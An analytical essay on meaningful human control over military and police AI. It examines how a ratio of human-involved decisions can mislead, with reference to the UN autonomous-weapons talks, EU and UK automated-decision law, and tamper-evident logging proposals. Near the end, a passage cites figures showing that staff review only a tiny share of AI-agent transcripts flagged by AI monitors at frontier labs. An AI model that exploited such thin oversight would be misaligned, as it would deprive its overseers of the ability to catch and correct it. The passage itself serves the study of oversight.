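# The proportion of human-involved decisions as a measure of meaningful human control

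## Meaningful human control and the idea of measuring it by a count

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and authority over a system to direct its use of force or coercion and to answer for it. The phrase is used mainly in the debate on autonomous weapons and has no agreed legal definition. The same concern arises wherever soldiers or police act on the output of AI systems that identify people and objects or recommend what to do about them. One proposed check on such systems is the human-involvement ratio, which is the number of decisions in which a human took part divided by all decisions counted over the same period.

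Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, came close to reporting such a ratio in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. He said that his forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and that military commanders would always make the final decisions on when to fire. He put the number of targets hit in the first twelve days at more than 5,500, according to Infobae's *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). In a fuller version of his remarks on the Czech site natoaktual.cz, he added that the tools could cut work that once took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority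 targets and help choose munitions.

Cooper gave an assurance but no count of approvals. Suppose Central Command published a count that supported him, with 5,500 targets and 5,500 human approvals, a ratio of 100 percent. Readers would learn that a person had approved every strike, but not how long each person looked, what that person could see apart from the machine's recommendation, or whether anyone had ever refused one. The average pace of about one target every three minutes, day and night, does not show how long each officer spent either, because many officers presumably worked in parallel. Human Rights Watch also notes that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties. Those critics and Cooper could both be right, since a person can approve every strike and still rely too heavily on the machine. If a police force reported that an officer had approved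 every stop suggested by a face-recognition system, the public would lack the same information.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons regulation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would remain under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what sort of control it had in mind. The organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

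Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning more fully in a briefing paper for Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), starting from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. That person would still appear in a log as a human who took part, so a simple count would include a form of involvement that early advocates of the term "meaningful human control" ruled out.

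People have defined "meaningful" in different ways. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also proposed that the weapon should be designed and tested for control, and that operators should be properly trained to use it. They asked whether the phrase names a new principle or only a way of complying with the existing law of war, and states still disagree about this. A new principle could forbid weapons that existing law permits, which gives governments developing such weapons a reason to resist it.

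The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". Its policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. They can exercise it well before the attack. A commander may decide where, when and why to use a weapon and then leave it to pick out particular targets. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare, the operational context and even the function within a single weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require anyone to approve each target. A force could therefore comply with it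 even if operators individually approved none of an autonomous weapon's engagements.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of this argument refers to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in the use of force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, no person takes part while the system runs, though people still built it, set its limits and switched it on. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic popularized these terms in *Losing Humanity* (2012).

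The terms describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. An operator on the loop of an air-defence battery may have only a few seconds to veto a launch. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for one hour has nobody in the loop during that hour, but may still have more control over what it hits than the operator does. Decision-support systems, which classify, rank or recommend but leave the final act to a person, have a human in the loop by design, so their ratio will be at or near 100 percent however well or badly the person does the job.

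### Two accounts of what makes control meaningful

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an influential philosophical answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their conduct when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They derived two conditions for control over a machine from this theory.

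The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. For example, a munition may be circling over a military vehicle when an ambulance pulls up alongside. Its commander would call off the attack because of the ambulance. If the munition strikes anyway, because nothing in its sensors, software or link to the commander registers it, the system fails the condition.

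Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand what the system can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. An official who signed the authorisation but has no idea how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters does not meet this condition.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a human to approve each action. On this account, a well-designed system could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, while a person's approval of every action would not guarantee control of a badly designed one. A count of approvals can provide evidence about tracking and tracing but does not measure them. How good that evidence is depends on what the approvers knew and could change.

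In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini started from three purposes that a human serves. As a fail-safe, the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive incidental harm. The person also secures accountability by meeting the conditions under which a court or commander can hold someone responsible for a violation. Finally, the person serves as a moral agent, because a human being, not a machine, should make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

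A record of approvals helps most with accountability because it attaches a name to each decision, though the person named may have known too little to deserve the blame. It helps less with the fail-safe role. To catch an error, a person needs time, skill and some source of information other than the system that made the error. Moral agency requires the person to weigh the decision, and a log entry looks the same whether or not they did. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued for rules that vary with the weapon and its use, with the stricter forms of control as the default, rather than a single level of control for every weapon.

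### The UN talks and the missing number

Governments have argued over these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. A group of governmental experts does the detailed work. Since 2024, its task has been to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

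The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Campaigners noticed the omission, and the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a September side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The draft still includes some specific measures. A human must assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. People must be able to deactivate it in time or rely on a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

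The draft sets no numerical threshold for human involvement, such as a percentage of decisions that a person must take or a minimum time for reviewing a target. Its scope helps explain why. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. When a weapon operates this way, the share of engagements that an operator approves individually is zero, and the drafters place human control in the limits that people set beforehand. The definition excludes systems that only recommend targets, for which the share of approvals would be the natural measure. States discussed that broader kind of military AI in separate informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing.

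The limit on engagements is the closest the draft comes to a number, but the draft gives no figure for it. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair had removed the limit from his proposed wording by the September session, and that Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were among those who wanted it back. Norway's delegate argued that a cap on engagements before some form of reauthorisation was a very practical way to keep outcomes in line with human judgement. A cap of ten, for instance, would guarantee at least one human authorisation for every ten engagements. The ICRC's delegate told the same meeting that the proposed measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", and gave the size of the area and the length of the operation as examples.

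Delegations disagreed more about what control is and when people exercise it. The chair's new wording reversed the order of the older phrase, to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older order could suggest continuous human control over a running weapon, whereas people might exercise judgment through design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation. Norway was sceptical and wanted humans to remain able to apply their judgement to the weapon, including when circumstances change. Singapore doubted that a similar proposal was feasible, since air-defence systems may face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Nigeria, by contrast, asked that "indirect" control not permit nominal or ineffective involvement. The ICRC held that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon,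 but that humans must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

That last position makes control depend partly on the machine. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that meaningful human control requires testing in realistic conditions and adequate predictability and reliability. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave, more approvals will not give people control over its effects.

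The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgment. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia said states should choose the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and require no constant direct human control.

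The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement (Associated Press, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). As of December 2026, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol on them, and its parties have until 2028 to produce one.

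### A count as a proxy

Understanding and authority leave few direct traces, so anyone who wants to check for human control has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what can't be measured directly. Schools, for example, use exam marks to judge how much pupils have learned. This works well enough as long as marks rise and fall with learning, but when teachers drill pupils on the likely questions, marks can go up without pupils learning more.

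The human-involvement ratio is a proxy of this kind. It is appealing because a force with good records could calculate it, whereas "meaningful" and "appropriate" have no unit of measurement. It would have the same weakness as the marks, because a force could raise the ratio by adding approvals without giving the people who approve any more time, information or power to refuse. Outsiders often lack the data to calculate it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks.

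## What counts as a decision and as human involvement

The human-involvement ratio is r = h/N, where N is the total number of decisions and h is the number in which a human took part. Before calculating it, an analyst has to define what counts as a decision, which fixes N, and what counts as taking part, which fixes h. There is no agreed definition of either, and different definitions can move the ratio for the same operation from almost nothing to 100 percent.

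### Counting decisions

The narrowest choice for N is the number of final acts, such as weapon engagements or police stops. A wider choice is the number of alerts or recommendations a system gives people. The widest counts every classification the system makes, including those that lead to nothing.

Suppose police set up a camera system at a railway station to compare passing faces with a watchlist. In one day it scans 100,000 faces and raises 200 alerts. Officers check every alert, dismiss 50 and stop 150 people.

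| Decisions counted | N | With a human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| Alerts | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Faces classified | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

All three ratios are correct. The count of stops leaves out the 50 dismissed alerts, when an officer visibly rejected the system's match. The count of alerts includes them but leaves out the 99,800 faces for which the system raised no alert. If someone on the watchlist walked past and the software failed to recognise them, that error is among the 99,800. Officers can't catch it as they can a false alarm, because nothing appears on their screen.

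Counting classifications also has drawbacks. Most classifications affect no one, and no police force will pay officers to look at 100,000 faces, so a figure of 0.2 percent does not by itself indicate poor control. The figure can also rise when oversight gets harder. If a technician lowers the match threshold and alerts double to 400, the same officers, still checking every alert, will have taken part in 0.4 percent of classifications but with half as much time for each alert. An analyst could also count comparisons instead of faces. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system makes a billion comparisons in the day, and the officers' original 200 checks come to 0.00002 percent of them.

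An officer who approves a military strike on a building sees the recommendation to strike it, but may not see the earlier output that classed the house next door as empty. A count of engagements includes the approval but not the classification, though an error in the classification could kill the neighbours.

A single engagement can also contain several decisions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. It describes the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun as targeting autonomously, using motion detectors, but not firing autonomously. The proportion of human-involved decisions for this gun would be 100 percent if an army counted trigger decisions and zero if it counted targeting decisions.

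The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, has drafted guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The ICO excludes cases where a machine merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A face-recognition alert fits the definition because the system evaluates a face and an officer may act on the result. The absence of an alert arguably fits too, because officers then let the person walk on.

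### Counting involvement

Human involvement in the most demanding sense means that a person reviews a single case and approves it before the system acts. In weaker senses, a person approves many cases at once, or watches the system run and can veto its actions. Some would also count the people who set the system's parameters, because they consider this a form of control exercised before deployment.

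Suppose a force carries out 1,000 engagements in a month. Operators approve 100 individually and 300 in batches, watch 400 with the power to veto, and leave 200 to run within limits that a commander set beforehand. The proportion of human-involved decisions is 10% if only individual approval counts as involvement, 40% if batch approval also counts, 80% if watching with a veto is added, and 100% if setting limits beforehand is included.

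| What counts as taking part | h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval only | 100 | 10% |
| Individual or batch approval | 400 | 40% |
| Any approval, or a chance to veto | 800 | 80% |
| Any of these, or parameters set beforehand | 1,000 | 100% |

The last definition makes the ratio uninformative. People set the limits of every system they build and switch on, so the ratio would be 100 percent for any weapon in any war.

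The chance to veto is hard to classify as involvement, because a count of vetoes doesn't show whether the operators noticed the engagements they let go ahead. If they vetoed 4 of the 400 they watched, they may have noticed all of the other 396 or only a few. If an analyst avoided this problem by counting only the occasions on which a person stepped in, a high figure would be a bad sign. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that a system requiring frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has design deficiencies. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS advises keeping such a system out of production until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

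Batch approval causes some of the largest swings in the ratio. Suppose a commander approves ten lists of 100 targets each. If an analyst counts the targets that an approval covers, h is 1,000 out of 1,000 and the ratio is 100 percent. If the analyst counts separate human acts, h is 10 and the ratio is 1 percent. The second figure is technically acts per target, not a share of decisions, but it better indicates how little attention the commander may have given each target. The cap on engagements that Norway wanted in the UN talks would set a minimum for the second figure.

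The 1 percent figure can mislead in the other direction. A commander who spends a day going through a list target by target gives one approval, the same as a commander who signs after a minute. Approvals of individual targets vary just as much, from careful study to "only reflexively pressing a button", a phrase from an American statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh.

### Weighting

The basic formula gives every decision the same weight. Suppose a force makes 1,000 decisions with the help of AI. A human takes part in 990 of them, such as which camera feed to watch next, but not in the other ten, which are decisions to kill. The ratio is 99 percent. If the force adds another 9,000 routine decisions with a human in each, the ratio rises to 99.9 percent, even though humans still take no part in the decisions to kill.

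One remedy is to give each decision *i* a weight *wᵢ* according to how serious it is. Writing *aᵢ* for the 1 or 0 that records whether a human took part, the weighted ratio is

r_w = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a routine decision has a weight of 1 and a lethal one a weight of *w*, the force in the example scores 990/(990 + 10*w*). The score falls to 50 percent when *w* is 99 and to about 9 percent when *w* is 1,000. The choice of weight largely determines the result, and I doubt any committee could agree on how many routine decisions a lethal one should count for.

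Weighting each decision by the number of people at risk is less objective than it sounds, because a targeting system often estimates that number itself.

Reporting a separate ratio for each class of decision is simpler. The force in the example would then publish 100 percent for routine decisions and 0 percent for lethal ones. Separate ratios also show changes that an overall ratio can hide. Suppose that in one year people take part in 810 of 900 routine decisions and 50 of 100 lethal ones, which makes 86 percent overall. The next year they take part in 475 of 500 routine decisions and 300 of 500 lethal ones. Involvement has risen from 90 to 95 percent in routine decisions and from 50 to 60 percent in lethal ones, yet the overall ratio has fallen to 77.5 percent because more of the decisions were lethal. Someone still has to decide which class each decision belongs to, which is difficult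 when a decision, such as labelling a man as a fighter, kills nobody itself but may lead to a strike.

### Token involvement in EU data-protection law

European law treats decisions differently when no human is involved, so data-protection lawyers have had to work out what counts as human involvement. Their answers concern police and civilian bodies. EU data-protection law does not govern military targeting, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

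Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Police work on criminal offences comes under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive instead. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The law can authorise exceptions if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

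Regulators treat a decision as "solely" automated when the human involvement is only nominal. A literal reading of the word would let an organisation escape both articles by having an official click once on each case. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities took the view that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator's consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), applies the same reading to the GDPR and the police directive, equating a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. An analyst who followed these regulators would record a rubber-stamped decision as a 0.

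The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has also ruled on which step counts as the decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

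In reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court said that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. The German court that referred the case had explained that SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it lacked the information. The CJEU also noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". If a bank employee signs every refusal, the proportion of human-involved decisions is 100 percent when counting the bank's decisions but zero when counting SCHUFA's scores, which are the relevant decisions under Article 22.

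A lawyer could argue by analogy that a police alert is the real decision when officers almost always act on it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, which is how the gap arose, whereas one police force may run the camera and make the stop. The ruling also interpreted the GDPR, not the directive for police. Still, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had already shown in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that the difficulty is general. They pointed out that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before a human is involved, and that an organisation with adequate human input overall may still decide some groups' cases entirely by machine.

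The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the change.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The United Kingdom has written the regulators' reading into statute. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The section uses the same words for general data protection and for the police. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's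 approval, that specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could change a police force's proportion of human-involved decisions even if its officers did nothing differently.

The Act sets a stricter test for human involvement than the literal word "solely" does, but it permits more automation than the law it replaced. Previously, British police could take a significant decision by solely automated means only if the law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies only to decisions based on sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone, and explicit consent can also lift it. A stop based on face recognition falls under this restriction if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant one. The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* allows police to automate other significant decisions if they inform the person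 and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Police can skip even those safeguards where an exemption is necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The ratio therefore depends on when someone calculates it. If a machine makes a decision alone on Monday and an officer reconsiders it on Thursday, the decision counts as fully automated in Wednesday's figures but could count as human-involved in Friday's, even though it may have affected the person since Monday.

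Parliament chose a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision therefore counts as human-involved if an officer could have objected to it, even if the officer never looked at it. The proportion of human-involved decisions in the same set could be 100 percent under this test and zero under the police test.

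According to the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, meaningful involvement under the general rules means that the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. On this approach, an organisation that reviews one case in ten has a ratio of 10 percent, however carefully it chooses the sample. The guidance is not about policing, but the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, written for the earlier police rules, similarly called for careful analysis of all the available data "rather than just a token review".

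### Mistaken assumptions about the human

A reviewer can formally meet a legal definition and still have little effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that organisations make about their reviewers and gives counterexamples. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so its recommendations do not change what Article 22 requires.

The EDPS disputes the assumption most relevant to the ratio, that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises it. Decision-support software has usually selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from it before anyone sees a recommendation. If the operator then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The paper gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in northern England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects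 into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This evidence is rather weak, since the paper relies on a news article and gives no figure for how often officers disagreed with the tool. Frequent agreement could also mean that the tool was often right.

A case from Poland is stronger evidence that formal authority can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A simple count would include every one of those decisions as human-involved, even in offices where managers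 forbade overrides.

Organisations may also assume that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person. The EDPS points out that software often cannot detect when a case is beyond its capabilities, and may carry on even when it registers high uncertainty. If so, the decisions made without a human will include some of the hardest ones. When a force automates 90 percent of cases and reserves 10 percent for people, the software selects the 10 percent, so the arrangement may be less cautious than it sounds.

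A check can also lose its value if it comes too late. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a wrongly identified suspect after reviewing the case, but that person has already been arrested. In the railway station example, the officers looked at each alert before stopping anyone. If they had stopped all 200 people first and compared faces afterwards, the force could still have reported human involvement in every case.

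Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. An analyst who adopted this presumption would score each such decision 0 and change it to 1 only with evidence that the reviewer did some work. This is harder than counting signatures, and the paper does not specify how heavy the reliance must be for the presumption to apply.

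### Two people instead of one

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This includes face recognition from cameras in public places. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a country can let a single officer confirm a match. If one officer checked each of the 200 alerts at the station, the ratio would be 100 percent under the exception and zero under the main rule.

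The two-person rule does not apply yet, because the duties for high-risk biometric systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Parliament and Council agreed on the new timetable for high-risk AI systems in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it took effect in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has barred police who use live face recognition in public places from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on its output.

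How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two people verify a match "separately". Suppose each reviewer overlooks one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will overlook the same false match about one time in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in five. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, but those logs would contain two names whether or not the reviewers judged independently.

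## The argument for using the ratio as a proxy

Nobody seems to have proposed the human-involvement ratio, under that name or a similar one, as a test of control over military or police AI. Searches of the web and research preprints in late 2026 found no such proposal, and no treaty, court or armed force that uses the ratio. The searches were few and did not cover case law, treaty drafts, military doctrine or police policy, so an example could exist. Anyone assessing the ratio has to build the case for it from related measures and from proposals with other aims.

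Researchers trying to put meaningful human control into practice tend to list conditions instead of counting decisions. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* has five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), context control, predictability and accountability. The closest thing to a numerical measure is in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which gives a state a weighted score for its ability to understand, predict and override a system, intervene in time, and audit the system's decisions afterwards. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30, though the paper found no published study in which experts had weighted this set of dimensions. High marks on some dimensions can offset a low mark on another, so if each runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 0.70.

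*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines meaningful human control as an arrangement in which humans can make all the moral decisions, such as whether to release a weapon, and machines make none. This comes close to requiring a ratio of 100 percent for moral decisions, although the paper doesn't mention a ratio. However, the definition lets machines carry out moral decisions that people have "premade", so a commander could satisfy it before the mission starts.

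### Older measures of human involvement

Robotics researchers have measured human involvement for much longer, usually as a share of time. Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, gave each robot two percentages that add up to 100. Autonomy is the share of time the robot carries out its task on its own, and intervention is the share in which a human operator must control it. NASA's Robonaut, whose operator moved its hands with special gloves, had 0 percent autonomy, while robots that gave museum tours came close to 100 percent. The robotic wheelchair Wheelesley scored 75 percent because it avoided obstacles and kept to the centre of its path by itself. Its user's share was only 25 percent, although the user decided where to go.

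Yanco and Drury also recorded the ratio of people to robots. They cautioned that this ratio alone did not fully describe how people controlled the robots, since two operators might agree on each command or send conflicting ones. Researchers still used simple measures. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo observed that their field rarely discussed autonomy beyond a one-dimensional measure of how much a robot operates without human intervention.

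*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a framework from a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework rates unmanned vehicles on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from humans. One measure of independence is intervention time divided by mission time, which is the human-involvement ratio with time in place of decisions. Others include the share of the mission plan that people prepared in advance, the operator's workload, and the level at which the operator gives orders, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual parts.

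The group had trouble comparing scores. People often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when both operate without human help. Huang and colleagues answered that the two might get the same number in different contexts, and that comparisons between programmes might not be feasible. The group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". By the same reasoning, people may take part in 80 percent of decisions for both a minesweeping boat and an armed drone over a city without controlling the two equally well.

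California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the times when the automated mode switches off or the test driver takes over. The number of disengagements per mile depends on the roads and the drivers as well as the quality of the software. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets, or tells its drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel, will report fewer disengagements with the same software.

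California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with metrics that describe safety-relevant events more precisely. Its April 2026 update to the regulations was the most significant since 2018, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing. Companies must now provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as the trade magazine CCJ reported in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. These metrics measure the dangers that concern a regulator more directly than the number of times a driver took over. The military equivalent would be a wartime count of wrongly identified targets and civilian casualties, which is much harder to obtain than braking data.

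### The case for counting

A count still has advantages over an assurance such as Admiral Cooper's that commanders make the final decisions. An analyst can calculate the ratio from a force's logs without judging anyone's state of mind. A second analyst using the same logs and definitions should get the same answer, so an auditor can catch a false figure.

The ratio may be most useful for detecting gradual change. Suppose officers in one unit individually approve 96 percent of engagements in January, 90 percent in March and 71 percent in June, while the definitions and the types of engagement stay the same. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over control. The unit may have switched on automatic approval for one kind of target when it was short of staff, then for another when the first seemed to work. A commander could plausibly say every month that humans remained in charge.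 The figures would still give a parliamentary committee or an inspector-general a reason to ask what happened between March and June, even if they disagreed about what meaningful human control is.

In another field, people already use counts to argue that human review is declining. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) draws on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published voluntarily about their internal use of AI agents. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and staff review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million, and staff review at most about 0.0001 percent of it. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its agents' internal coding sessions were sent for review. Figures for a single period can't show a trend, but outsiders could follow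 one if the companies kept publishing figures calculated the same way.

### Records that a state cannot quietly alter

A ratio is only as reliable as the logs used to calculate it, and the armed force being assessed usually keeps those logs. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way around this problem for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for such a ban.

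The same drone might fire on an operator's command or by itself, depending on its software. Governments would regard an inspection of the software as far too intrusive, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they had happened. Altmann (2024) later pointed out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if governments allowed an inspection, they could load a different version soon afterwards.

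When an operator attacks a target, the control console would save the images and data on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, would store only the time and a short code computed from the record, called a hash. If anyone changes a single bit of the record, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

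The console would immediately send the hash and time, together called a use-of-force identifier, to a second glass box on the weapon. This second box would also detect the shot and record its time. Inspectors from an international body would collect the identifiers during regular visits. If they later had questions about an attack, the state would hand over the full record and the inspectors would recompute its hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack. An identifier issued before the shot would show that the weapon had been in contact with the console when it fired.

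Altmann suggests that inspectors wait to examine a record until it is no longer useful to an enemy, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. They could check attacks at random or in response to suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could direct. Random checks can work with fairly small samples. Suppose a force carries out 5,000 attacks, and the records of 50 would show that no operator gave the command. A random sample of 100 records has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of those 50, and a sample of 300 has more than a 95 percent chance.

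Gubrud and Altmann wanted a human decision for every use of force, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. They did not propose a ratio, and a military that scored 99 percent would have broken the rules of their treaty. But their glass boxes could supply both numbers needed for a ratio, since the box on the weapon would count shots and the box at the console would count commands.

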